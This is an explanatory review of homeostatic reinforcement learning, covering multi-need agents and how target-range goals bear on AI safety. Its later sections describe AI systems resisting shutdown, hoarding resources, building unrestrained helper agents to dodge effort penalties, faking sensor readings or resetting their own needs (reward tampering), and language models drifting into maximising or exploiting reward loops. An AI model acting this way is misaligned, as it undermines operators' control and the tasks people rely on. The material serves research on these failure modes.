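The 2024 version had two resources, with set points of 1 and 2, and ran for 6,000 to 14,000 steps. Fatigue no longer counted toward the drive, so rest helped the agent only by letting it move again. The agent approached the first set point by about step 6,000 and the second by about step 8,000, and stayed near both in the longer runs. Throughout, about 30 per cent of its actions were random. Early in training, both internal levels fell to zero and then below it, which Laurencon and colleagues call a shock state. They consider their agent's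 continued exploration an advantage over another foraging study, which ended an episode when its agent strayed too far from the set point. But a concentration can't be negative, and an animal in that state would be dead. The experiment shows that the agent can learn to regulate its body if it survives long enough, but not that it can survive while learning. Neither paper compared the agent with a different learner or reward, so the value of modelling the body is still unknown.

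### One learner for each need

An agent with several needs can combine them into one drive, or train a separate learner for each need and let the learners compete for control of its actions. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared the two designs in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*.

The agent's world was a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different corner. The agent started in the centre and could see only the three-by-three block of squares around it. Its four internal variables each had a set point of 5, started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 per step. Without resources, the variables would reach zero after 125 steps, but the agent did not die, and training continued for 30,000 steps without a reset.

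The single learner was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. Its reward was the drop in the combined drive, with n = 4 and m = 2. The modular agent had four smaller networks, each with a reward based on only one variable. All four networks took the agent's surroundings and all four internal variables as input. The agent summed the networks' values for each action and took the action with the highest total.

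Suppose the food network assigns a value of 6 to going left and 1 to going right, while the water network assigns them 2 and 5. The totals are 8 and 6, so the agent goes left. As it eats, the food network's value for going left falls, and the agent eventually turns toward the water.

Dulberg and colleagues made the comparison fair in two ways. The two designs had the same total number of trainable parameters, about 1.09 million. They also searched for the settings that worked best for the single learner, including a discount factor of 0.5, and used these for both designs. The modular agent still did better in every test:

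| Test | Single learner | One learner per need |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce random actions gradually over 1 to 10,000 steps | Improved with longer exploration | Did about equally well with any length, and with 1 step matched or beat the best single learners |
| Bring all variables to their set points | Overshot at first and took longer to settle | Settled sooner |
| Fix one variable at 20 halfway through training | Lost control of the other three, with no clear recovery | Kept the other three steady |

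Both designs still took 1 per cent of their actions at random after the exploration period. Dulberg and colleagues explain the first result by arguing that actions that exploit what one learner knows also serve as exploration for another. When hunger drives the agent to the food corner, the water network learns about squares it would not have led the agent to. When thirst later drives the agent elsewhere, the food network learns about that place. Changing needs therefore keep the agent moving, and a designer doesn't have to decide how much random behaviour it needs.

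The same four researchers extended the work in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), which compared the designs in a wider range of environments. Modular agents again explored without outside encouragement. They also coped better when the environment changed and maintained homeostasis well as the number of needs increased. Further analysis suggested that exploration and more efficient internal representations accounted for both results.

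### Whether the modules or the formula made the difference

The 2022 comparison changed the reward as well as the architecture. Let x₁ to x₄ be the four deviations. With n = 4 and m = 2, the two agents' rewards were drops in different quantities:

single learner: √(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + x₃⁴ + x₄⁴)

four modules together: x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄²

Because of the root, an unrelated need lowers the value of an outcome, and this effect was very large in the test with the fixed variable. A variable stuck at 20 is 15 units above its set point, so it contributes 15⁴ = 50,625 to the sum under the root. Suppose one other variable is 1 unit short and the rest are at their set points. Before the change, correcting that shortage gave either agent a reward of 1. Afterwards, the module responsible still receives 1, but the single learner receives √50,626 − √50,625, or about 0.002, a roughly 450-fold reduction.

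Dulberg and colleagues note that the fixed variable no longer produces any reward, but they don't discuss how it affects the rewards for the other variables. That effect could explain much of the single learner's failure. The formula also makes the single learner's rewards smaller as the number of needs grows. If N needs are equally unmet, the combined reward for a small improvement in one of them is 1/√N of the reward that need's module would receive, or half with four needs and a third with nine.

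A fairer test would train a single network on the sum of the four separate rewards. If this network also kept the other variables steady, the formula would explain the result. This objection applies less to the exploration result, because the two rewards differ much less in ordinary conditions. That result needs another control, however, because four networks with different random starting weights will produce somewhat different outputs even when trained on the same reward. Training all four on the combined reward would show whether exploration depends on separate needs or only on having several networks.

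A disadvantage of adding up separately learned values is that, in Q-learning, each module values an action as if that module will control every later action. Suppose food and water are each one step away in opposite directions, each is worth 10 to its own module, and reaching one puts the other too far away to matter. Going to the food has a total value of 10. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, each module values waiting at 9, as if the agent will go to that module's resource on the next step. Waiting therefore has a total value of 18, so the agent keeps waiting and neither eats nor drinks. At γ = 0.5 the total for waiting is only 10, the same as for going. The heavy discounting in Dulberg and colleagues' experiment may therefore have hidden a problem that would appear in tasks that require more planning. The Reward Bases model avoids this error because it learns each need's value from what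 the whole animal does.

### Memory and food that moves

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation* (Yoshida, 2025) tested whether a homeostatic agent could keep adapting after training ended. The agent had one variable, energy, and could rest or choose one of three arms. One arm gave food with a probability of 0.9, and the food had a 1 per cent chance of moving at each step. Energy fell by 0.05 per step and rose by 0.12 with food, and the agent died if its energy reached 1 unit above or below the set point.

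With these numbers, an agent that starts at the set point starves after 20 steps without food. If it chooses arms at random, it takes in an average of 0.036 per step, less than it uses. If it always chooses the right arm, it takes in 0.108 per step and dies of excess after about 17 steps. To balance its energy, it has to choose the right arm on about 46 per cent of steps and rest for most of the others.

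The simplest agent received only its current energy level as input, and it survived for long only when the food happened to stay in one arm. The proposed agent also received its last action, and its network had memory between steps, so it could detect that an arm had stopped raising its energy and try another. It survived much longer, and did better when given its last four energy readings instead of one. A third agent, which also received the reward as an input, quickly learned to survive the maximum of 2,000 steps. Yoshida averaged the results over 20 runs for each design.

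The simplest agent could not locate the food from its energy level, so its failure isn't evidence against homeostatic reward. Of the other two agents, one received several energy readings and could work out the reward from them, since the reward is the difference between two drives. The other received the reward directly as an input, so its network didn't have to learn the calculation, which helped in this task.

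A network with this kind of memory might also learn how its world works, without a separate part trained to predict it. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* discusses this possibility and outlines a hypothetical architecture. Other work has kept the homeostatic objective and changed the optimiser. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) describes foraging agents that minimise a combination of homeostatic error and a penalty for movement. In one-dimensional worlds, the researchers calculated the best policy with optimal control methods, and in two dimensions they used an evolutionary algorithm to find the network's weights.

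### What the designer still supplies

Homeostatic agents don't need a separate reward for each task, but their designers still have to specify many other things. In the nutrition study, Yoshida and colleagues chose the set points, the rate of decay, the effect of each food, the limits beyond which the animal died and the weights of the two nutrients. They also gave it sensors that already distinguished red food from blue. Laurencon and colleagues supplied the drive function and the fatigue thresholds, and acknowledged that a large number of internal variables could make learning difficult.

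These choices can determine the result. If food in the three-armed task had provided 0.17 energy instead of 0.12, an agent choosing arms at random would have gained slightly more energy on average than it spent, so finding the food would have mattered much less. A study that reports one set of values shows that homeostatic reward can produce a behaviour, but not how often it would do so.

Yoshida et al. say that the complexity of the reward is "outsourced" to the interaction between the body and the environment. This is a fair description, so the objective explains only part of what the agents do. An animal rewarded for each ball of food would also have to learn to walk and navigate. The objective makes the animal stop when it has had enough and switch when another need becomes greater. The failure of the food-capture reward and the way behaviour changed with the weights both support this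 division. The three metabolisms, by contrast, changed behaviour while the reward formula stayed the same.

Once an agent can keep its variables at their set points, further skill brings it no more reward. In a grid with permanent resources in the corners, for example, there is soon nothing left to learn. An agent will keep learning only if its world keeps creating new threats to its internal state, such as when the food moves, competitors arrive or the climate changes. This limits claims that homeostasis can drive learning without end. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* reports that agents can continually acquire new behaviour from bodily information and motivation alone, but that can continue only in a world that keeps changing in this way.

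An experiment could measure how much the world and the objective each contribute to an agent's skills by training agents with the same body in increasingly difficult worlds, giving one group a homeostatic reward and the other a fixed reward for food. If both groups acquire new skills at the same rate, the skills come from the world. If only the homeostatic group learns to store food for a shortage or to leave a rich site before another need becomes urgent, those behaviours come from the objective.

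## Homeostatic goals as a way to make AI safer

A homeostatic agent has no more reward to gain once it has brought its variables to their set points. This limits how much it will learn, but some AI safety researchers consider it an advantage because they worry about agents that pursue a quantity without limit. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which converts everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips.

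### The case for target ranges

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, suggests that an agent with homeostatic drives would get less and less reward from turning the world into paperclips. Pihlakas (2025), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, adds that too much of a homeostatic variable is bad for the goal the agent is pursuing. Suppose an agent has a target of 100 paperclips, and its drive is the square of its distance from that target. With no paperclips, its drive is 10,000. Making 100 gives it a total reward of 10,000, making 200 gives 0, and making 300 gives −30,000.

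Having several needs also discourages an agent from sacrificing the others for one. If an agent is 10 units short of both energy and cooling and can supply only 10 units in total, a reward of one point per unit makes every split equally good. If the drive is instead the sum of the squared deficits, spending everything on energy reduces it from 200 to 100, while an even split reduces it to 50.

Pihlakas proposes target ranges only for goals that have a natural limit. For open-ended goals such as earning money, Pihlakas suggests diminishing returns, for example a reward that grows with the logarithm of the amount. This slows the pursuit without ending it, since going from one billion to two billion adds as much reward as going from 100 to 200.

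Muraven (2017), in *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation*, used psychology to make an earlier version of this argument. People rarely pursue only one goal, partly because their goals conflict and partly because suppressing the other goals gets harder over time. Muraven recommends giving AI a similar fatigue, so that it eventually switches goals even when the current one is going well.

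Humans are mixed evidence that homeostatic goals would make AI safer, because homeostatic needs do not prevent addiction or overeating. Mineault and colleagues themselves note that food never becomes completely unrewarding, and they list many obstacles to working out the brain's reward functions precisely enough to copy them. People may also be moderate partly because their power is limited, since even someone who overeats cannot turn a city's worth of resources into food.

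### Three meanings of "bounded"

A bounded objective, in the sense used so far, has a best attainable amount. Writers on AI safety also use "bounded" for a cap on the total reward, or for a limit on the agent's effort and side effects. A goal can have one of these properties without the others:

| Goal | Best amount | Cap on total reward | Limit on effort or side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the squared distance from 100 paperclips | Yes | Yes | No |
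| Make paperclips, each worth half as much as the one before | No | Yes | No |
| Reduce thirst, with no punishment as thirst grows back | Yes | No | No |

Neither a best amount nor a cap restricts what an agent does to reach its target. Suppose an agent has to warm a room from 17 °C to 20 °C, so its drive starts at 9. The room's heater works 99 per cent of the time, which gives an average reward of 8.91. If the agent also takes over the local power station, the chance of success rises to 99.999 per cent and the average reward to 8.9999. The agent gains only about 0.09, but its goal includes no penalty for taking over the station.

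The advantage of a bounded goal is that this gain is so small. A penalty of 1 for interfering with the power station would outweigh it, whereas an agent that earned a point per paperclip would accept the same penalty to make two extra paperclips. A bounded goal therefore makes a limit on side effects easier to enforce. The designer still has to write that limit, so Pihlakas lists harm avoidance and "laziness" as separate traits that an agent should learn.

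The penalty also has to be large enough to deter extreme actions at the worst deficit the agent might face. When the drive is 10,000, an extra one per cent chance of success is worth 100 in expected reward. Anyone who can push one of the agent's variables far from its target can therefore make extreme actions worthwhile again.

Capping an agent's reward doesn't ensure that it will complete its task. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) found that agents with a capped homeostatic reward mostly failed their task when they could reset their own needs.

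### Certainty and future needs

An agent with a limited target could still use unlimited resources to make sure that it has reached it. *Superintelligence 12*, a discussion of a chapter from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes an agent whose only goal is to have ten paperclips. Even when it seems to have them, it gains more by checking again than by stopping, because the gain from each check shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. For example, if the agent is 99 per cent sure and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, the next three checks are worth 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009 per cent of the goal's value.

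A small penalty for effort would make the agent stop checking after a few rounds. Competing needs are a weaker safeguard, because a capable agent could build a machine to count paperclips while it attended to its other needs. A deadline would also help, because if the goal is to have ten paperclips at noon, checking them after noon achieves nothing. But the agent could still do a lot of damage before then.

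Homeostatic agents partly avoid this problem if they compute drive from what they sense. A robot whose reward depends on its battery reading has nothing to check when the reading is at its target. But it will need a charged battery tomorrow too, which gives it a reason to accumulate resources. Mineault and colleagues suggest that water stops being rewarding when thirst ends because the body cannot store it effectively, while food stays somewhat rewarding because the body can store its energy as fat. An AI could store energy, money and computing power, and a target range for its battery would not limit how many generators it built.

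How much the agent hoards would depend partly on its discount factor. If γ = 0.99 per day, a power cut a year away counts for 2.6 per cent as much as one today, so the agent has little reason to prepare. If γ = 0.9999, it counts for 96 per cent as much. Heavy discounting would reduce hoarding, but it would also make the agent bad at long projects, which people often want an AI to do.

### Moderate agents that build maximisers

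A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option that meets a set threshold instead of looking for the best one. In 2011 Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that satisficers may be as dangerous as maximisers. A maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected value and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so giving a maximiser the same goal can only improve the expected result. A satisficer that can rewrite itself may reach its threshold most easily by becoming a maximiser.

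A commenter on the post gave the example of a satisficer that wants to expect at least nine paperclips from a game show that starts with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets eight. If it wins, the host offers it nine, and then ten if it refuses the nine. The satisficer knows that it would accept the nine, so it expects only 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for ten and expects 9, so the satisficer has to turn itself into a maximiser before the toss.

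Armstrong's satisficer values extra paperclips but settles for fewer. A homeostatic agent with a target of nine would instead score very badly if a machine made as many paperclips as possible. However, it could still benefit from a machine that worked constantly to keep the number at exactly nine, because penalizing excess paperclips does not limit the effort spent on meeting the target.

An agent can also use helpers to get around a penalty for effort. If the penalty covers the agent's own work but not a helper's, the agent has a reason to build a helper that works without restraint. To prevent this, the designer would have to penalise the agent for whatever its helpers do, which requires a reliable way to recognise them. Pihlakas plans a benchmark in which an agent can create two types of subagent, one of them a runaway optimiser, and has to learn to create only the other type.

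Another commenter suggested that having several goals would help, since maximising one could ruin another. Armstrong replied that an agent can combine several thresholds into one, for example by requiring its smallest surplus over any of them to be positive, so the original argument still applies. Another reply was that an agent with many things to look after is more likely to protect something its designer forgot to list. This is plausible if the forgotten thing supports a listed one. For example, an agent that needed clean air and healthy crops would probably protect rivers, but one that needed only electricity and cooling might not.

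### Self-preservation and shutdown

An agent can meet its needs only while it is running, so it may have a reason to resist shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) argues that agents other than maximisers can have this problem too. In its simplest example, Pac-Man can die immediately or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death has the highest value in two of them, and one of the fruits does in the other four. Even an agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two times out of three.

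Their theorem extends this counting argument to any decision-making method that a designer can redirect from one outcome to another by changing its settings. However, the theorem concerns most possible settings, and designers don't choose settings at random. For a homeostatic agent, calculating how shutdown affects its reward is more informative.

If reward is the drop in drive, shutdown affects an agent's total reward in the same way as sudden death. An agent at its set point loses no reward when its operator switches it off, so it has no reason to resist, but one with a large deficit would lose the reward for recovering and so would have a reason to recharge before shutdown.

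Penalizing death directly makes an agent avoid fatal accidents, but if the penalty also applies to shutdown, it gives the agent a strong reason to prevent that too. The designer therefore has to score a shutdown by the operator differently from a dead battery. Even then, an agent that was at its set point but expected deficits ahead would score higher if it could get its operator to switch it off.

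### Tests in a gridworld

Pihlakas released a set of benchmarks in 2024 and revised it in 2025. The benchmarks place agents in a five-by-five grid and score eating, hunger, overeating and other outcomes separately. Pihlakas trained three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, each with three network designs, in 100 trials of about a million steps each. The comparison also included random choice, hand-written rules and the language model GPT-4o mini, which had only one trial per task. The table gives average scores on layouts not used in training.

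| Task | Random choice | Best trained agent | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.9 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Keep food within a range | −90.8 | −90.7 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
| Keep food and drink within a range | −181.8 | −182.1 | −185.5 | 16.1 |
| Share one food source, with no penalty for overeating | −87.5 | −81.8 | 11.4 | 41.5 |

The best trained agents learned to find food when more was always better, but did no better than random choice when they had to keep food within a range. Even when training and testing used the same layout, the best score on the food-range task rose only to −72.9. The task is possible, since the hand-written rules succeeded at it.

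GPT-4o mini and some of the trained agents averaged −92.75 with food alone and exactly twice that, −185.50, with food and drink. An agent cannot stand at the food and the water at the same time, so these agents were probably neglecting both, and the results do not show that they were greedy.

The choice of reward may explain part of the failure. Pihlakas's agents lost points on every step outside the target range, whereas Yoshida et al. found in 2021 that rewarding the drop in drive worked better. Other agents trained with that kind of reward have learned to balance two nutrients or four resources. Training the same algorithms on the drop in drive in Pihlakas's grid would show whether they do poorly with target ranges in general or only when penalized for each step outside them.

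### Language models that drift into maximising

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025; revised 2026) removed the grid and gave language models the same kind of problem as text. At each of 100 steps, the model received the current levels, its past actions and its rewards, and replied with the amount to consume. *BioBlue* tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, running each task ten times per model.

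Both models mostly succeeded when they had one variable to regulate. With two independent variables, they often regulated both for a while and then pushed one far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both variables near their targets for about 40 steps, then kept consuming for one of them until that variable was 227 units too high. In another, it raised its consumption by 5 units at a time. By step 99, it was consuming 325 units in one step, and the variable was 10,984 units above its target.

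The rewards in this task were only partly homeostatic. The model earned one point for each unit it consumed and lost ten points per unit of deviation when a variable was more than 10 units from its target. A model that attended only to the points for consumption would behave much as the models did in these runs. But the total reward gave the model no reason to ignore the penalties, since at step 99 it earned 325 points for consumption and lost 109,840 for excess. The models failed to pursue the goal set by the rewards, so the result is better evidence about their reliability than about the safety of homeostatic goals.

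A third task had no targets. The models divided 10 units per step between two goals with diminishing returns, and they lost points if the totals became unequal. Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the units fairly evenly at first but soon gave everything to one goal, and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. By then, a unit given to the neglected goal would have earned about seven times as much, even before counting the penalty for imbalance. A hint that balance helps improved performance but did not eliminate the failures.

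Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may copy their own recent actions or fall back on maximising when uncertain. The steady rise of 5 units at a time looks more like a model continuing a number pattern than one pursuing a goal. Hiding the past actions would help to tell these explanations apart, because it should stop the copying but not a tendency to maximise.

The study gives no overall failure rates, and its tables show runs selected to illustrate failures, so readers cannot tell how common the drift was. Both models were small and date from 2024, and current models may behave quite differently. A useful replication on current models would include a version without points for consumption and report how many runs drifted.

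### Needs that depend on other people

Some researchers want to use homeostasis to make machines care about others. *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, 2019) discusses machines that regulate their own bodies. Yoshida and Man build on that work in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) with agents whose bodies are vulnerable, so that an agent in poor condition is less able to look after itself. They tested whether one such agent would help another.

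In their simplest experiment, one agent controlled the food and could eat it or pass it to a partner that had no other source. Each agent's energy was high or low, and high energy fell to low with a probability of 0.1 per step. An episode ended if either agent stayed low for ten steps. The agent with the food learned under four conditions:

| Condition | Sees the partner's energy | Partner's drive counts at half weight | What the agent learned |
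|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely shared |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely shared |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Shared often, without regard to need |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Shared more selectively, when the partner was low |

Both agents survived for long periods only when the partner's drive counted toward the reward. The same was true in two environments where agents could move. In one of them, an agent that ran too low on energy could not move until the other brought it food.

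This result is unsurprising given the reward. Low energy adds about 2.9 to an agent's own drive, and relieving the partner earns the agent half of that, or about 1.5. If the agent's own energy is high, passing the food carries only a one-in-ten risk of losing 2.9, an average loss of about 0.3. When the partner's drive doesn't count, sharing carries the same risk but earns no reward. An agent rewarded for drops in drive also loses nothing when an episode ends at its set point, so it has no incentive to keep its partner alive just to prevent that ending.

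Yoshida and Man also tested agents that had to infer their partner's state from its expression. Each agent first learned how its own expressions corresponded to its own energy, then applied this to its partner. In the grid environment, pairs survived for an average of 2,812 steps in the best version with full empathy, compared with about 350 with cognitive empathy alone. The method relies on both agents expressing the same internal state in the same way, which the experimenters guaranteed by giving them identical expression networks. A machine could not learn human expressions from its own body this way, so it would need another source of information about how people feel.

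Extending this to people would also require the designer to choose a set point for human welfare. An agent that treated every departure from calm as a deficit might try to prevent grief, ambition or difficult conversations. It might also learn to improve how people appear to feel instead of how they actually feel.

### Whether machines with needs could suffer

Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of morally relevant computations inside an AI. *Superintelligence 12* gives the example of an AI that simulates people to study their psychology and then destroys them. A machine built to have needs could itself be the victim. Yoshida and Man cite Damasio's theory that feelings arise from homeostasis. If it is correct, a machine with a vulnerable body is more likely to suffer than one that only counts paperclips.

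A set point alone is probably not enough for suffering, since a thermostat has one. Negative rewards are not good evidence of suffering either. For an agent that runs forever, adding 5 to every reward can make them all positive without changing which policy is best, and it would be strange if this change ended any suffering. Anyone who thinks such machines could suffer has to explain what else matters, such as how a deficit affects the rest of the system or whether the machine represents the deficit as its own.

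Coupling a machine to people's needs could increase the risk, because a machine that shared the distress of a thousand people would almost always have a deficit. Designers could reduce the risk by making the machine ignore small deviations and by pausing it before its energy ran low. But pausing it would remove much of the vulnerability that Yoshida and Man consider essential.

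## Agents that can reset their own needs

A robot with a homeostatic reward can earn it by charging its battery, but it may also be able to do so by altering the battery gauge. This is reward tampering, in which an agent raises its reward by changing the reward process or its inputs instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Researchers often call it wireheading, after the rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains.

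### Where tampering can happen

Suppose the robot's battery should hold 10 units but holds only 6, and its drive is the squared deficit, 16. The robot is supposed to finish a delivery and then recharge at the depot. It could also bring its drive to zero in other ways:

| What the robot changes | Example | Real charge afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The reading | Makes the gauge show 10 | 6 |
| The set point | Lowers the target to 6 | 6 |
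| The drive function | Multiplies every deficit by zero | 6 |
| The charge itself, by a shortcut | Skips the delivery and plugs in at a café | 10 |

Each of these earns a reward of 16. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with a reward function from tampering with its inputs. The set point and the drive function belong to the reward function, and the gauge reading is an input. Plugging in at the café is what the paper calls gaming rather than tampering, because the gauge is accurate and the reward function works as written. The designer's mistake was to reward a full battery when the aim was a finished delivery.

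In simulations, it is less clear whether resetting a need counts as input tampering. A real battery has a charge regardless of what its gauge shows, but a simulated agent's hunger is often just a number in memory. Resetting that number is input tampering only if the designer meant it to record something else, such as whether the agent has eaten.

If the robot fakes its reading, it still cannot earn more in total than its starting drive, because its drive cannot fall below zero. If it rewrites the drive function to give negative numbers, this limit disappears and its drive can fall forever. The limit also fails if the program uses the latest set point to compute the drives both before and after a step. With a set point of 10, charging from 6 to 10 earns 16. If the robot then lowers the set point to 6, running down from 10 to 6 earns another 16, and it can repeat the cycle indefinitely.

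### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite everything it observes. They argued that a reward-seeking agent, once confident enough that the box existed, would use it to show itself the maximum reward permanently. If the maximum is 1 and the agent expects an average of 0.5 without the box, two-thirds confidence is enough.

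They reached the same conclusion about an agent that receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and can reach it only once. Its total reward is capped, but each step of delay halves the reward's value. If the real goal takes ten steps and the box can fake reaching it in three, the agent should use the box even if it assigns only a 1 in 128 probability to the box existing.

An agent rewarded only for reducing its drive has an incentive to fake its own readings. A robot that fakes a full battery immediately gets reward equal to its whole starting drive, while real charging takes longer and cannot earn more. Everitt and colleagues point out that the incentive to fake an observation is weaker if the agent needs the same observation to choose its actions. This gives little protection here, because the robot loses no reward from a flat battery while the gauge shows full, so it has no reason to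 find out the real charge.

### An experiment with a reset button

Metoyer's November 2026 study gave agents a task as well as needs. In DoorKey, an agent in a small grid had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it had to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Finishing quickly earned a reward of nearly 1, and finishing at the time limit earned 0.1.

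The agent's three needs were to explore, to grasp and to open. Each started at 0.5 and rose by a fixed amount per step, up to a maximum of 1. A view that was new in that episode reduced the need to explore by 0.1. Picking up the key cleared the need to grasp, and opening the door cleared the need to open. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Reward was the drop in drive. When these rewards are summed over an episode, the intermediate drives cancel, and the final drive cannot be negative, so the total reward from drive reduction cannot exceed 0.75.

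Metoyer took the grid software's seventh action, which does nothing in these tasks, and made it reset all three needs to zero. Using it at the start gives a reward of 0.75, and using it again immediately gives none. The agent also gains nothing by waiting for its needs to grow back, just as a rat gains nothing by staying thirsty before it drinks.

The best policy is to press the button and then do the task. The median shortest route in DoorKey was 17 steps. On a route of that length, an agent that presses first gets 0.75 from relief and about 0.82 from the goal at γ = 0.99, for a total of nearly 1.6, minus a little because needs grow back. An agent that never finishes the task can get at most 0.75. Metoyer replayed short solutions with one or two presses on 200 layouts of each task, and the lowest return was 1.46.

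Metoyer also calculated the exact best policy for a simpler grid without the need to explore. Under this policy, the agent pressed once when its needs grew slowly and twice when they grew faster, and it reached the goal both times. Tampering added only 0.012 and 0.048 to the total, because the agent relieves its needs anyway when it picks up the key and opens the door.

### What the agents learned

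Metoyer trained the agents with PPO for two million steps per run and did 20 runs per setting. PPO can normalise its learning signal by rescaling it within each small batch so that its spread is always the same. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes near the end of training.

| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved without the button | Solved with the button |
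|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey, the button reduced the number of solved runs from 71 to 2 out of 80. Agents with the button collected 93 to 96 per cent of the possible relief but earned less than half the total reward of the best solutions. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent of episodes, and they wandered until time had almost run out.

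The trained agents' choices were close to random overall. An agent choosing at random among the seven actions would press the button on 14 per cent of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6 to 10 per cent of steps when needs grew slowly and 19 to 27 per cent when they grew faster. Metoyer's summary is that PPO failed to learn the task. This is more accurate than saying that it learned to tamper, and calling the agents addicted to the button would be misleading.

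The homeostatic reward helped agents solve DoorKey, but it hurt them when the button was added. With normalisation on, agents that received only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the homeostatic reward, with needs growing at 1/160, raised this to all 20, and adding the button as well lowered it to 1.

Charging for each press restored the task. The next table shows DoorKey with growth of 1/160 and normalisation on.

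| Cost per press | Solved | Share of steps on which agents pressed | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

Metoyer had predicted that with a penalty of 0.1 per press, 17 of the 20 agents would still press at least once per episode and only 3 would solve the task, but 7 pressed that often and all 20 solved it. A rough calculation may explain why this penalty was enough. After discounting, an agent that acts at random loses, per episode, about 14 times the penalty for one press. With a penalty of 0.1, that loss is 1.4, almost twice the maximum reward from relief, but with a penalty of 0.01 it is 0.14. If this is the reason, the change in behavior should occur at a penalty of about 0.05, which Metoyer did not test.

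### Why learning failed

Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. An agent that presses at random already gets most of the available relief, so it has little more to gain by meeting its needs better. Presses also bring reward immediately and often, while an untrained agent rarely reaches the goal. When PPO normalises each batch, the frequent rewards for pressing may set the scale and reduce the weight of the occasional reward for reaching the goal.

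The training logs are consistent with this. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents with the button reached the goal at some point, half of them within about 27,000 steps. But of the 77 that reached it and still failed, only 7 had partly learned to reach it before their success declined, whereas Metoyer had expected at least a fifth. Most of the agents therefore never learned the task.

Part of the failure may have a simpler cause, because the button removes the rewards for finding the key and opening the door. At the start of an episode, picking up the key gives a reward of 0.25. If the agent presses the button about every seven steps, its need to grasp stays around 0.04, and picking up the key gives a reward of about 0.002. These rewards seem to be what made the homeostatic reward useful, because agents whose needs never grew back learned about as quickly as agents whose needs did.

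Losing this guidance could explain the failures in DoorKey with normalisation off, where agents with only the task reward also solved 0 of 20 runs. In KeyCorridor, agents with only the task reward solved all 20 runs and agents with the button solved none, so lost guidance cannot explain the failures and the relief from pressing must have interfered with learning. An experimenter could separate the two effects by letting the button reset only the need to explore, so that the key and the door still gave their full reward.

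Language models can also get stuck on an exploit that earns less reward than they could get another way. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models on a boat race that rewarded crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The models learned to step back and forth over one tile, which earned about 22 points per episode, although completing laps would have earned about 50. A small bonus for varied choices did not help, and a larger one made the models' output incoherent. More variety would probably not help Metoyer's agents either, since they already acted almost at random.

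These results show that an agent's objective alone does not fully predict what it will do. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) make a similar point in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. They gave two versions of a learning algorithm the same feedback, and the version without a statistical correction could converge on tampering. The proof of the 0.75 cap is correct, but it only limits what the agent can earn, and the learner still has to find the policy that earns the most.

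Metoyer's experiment used two small tasks and one learning algorithm, with almost the same settings throughout. The button was always within reach, and the needs did not affect the agent's ability to act, so resetting them did no damage. Metoyer wrote down predictions before most rounds of training and reports that 9 of 23 hypotheses failed. The fall from 71 solved runs to 2 is convincing even though readers cannot check the self-reported dates of those predictions.

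### Farming a paid event

Metoyer distinguishes tampering from farming, in which the agent repeats a rewarded event. Some DoorKey agents without a reset button repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up, since each pick-up relieved the need to grasp. With normalisation on, none of 20 agents did this when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 4 did at 1/60, 9 at 1/40, and 18 at 1/30.

Farming was a bad strategy because, while an agent kept its need to grasp low, its needs to explore and open rose almost to their maximum of 1. This raised the drive to about 2, far above its starting value. At the fastest growth rate, 1/20, farmers lost between 1.3 and 1.5 per episode. But a single repeat can be worthwhile. At that rate, the best solution Metoyer found included one extra pick-up on 199 of 200 layouts.

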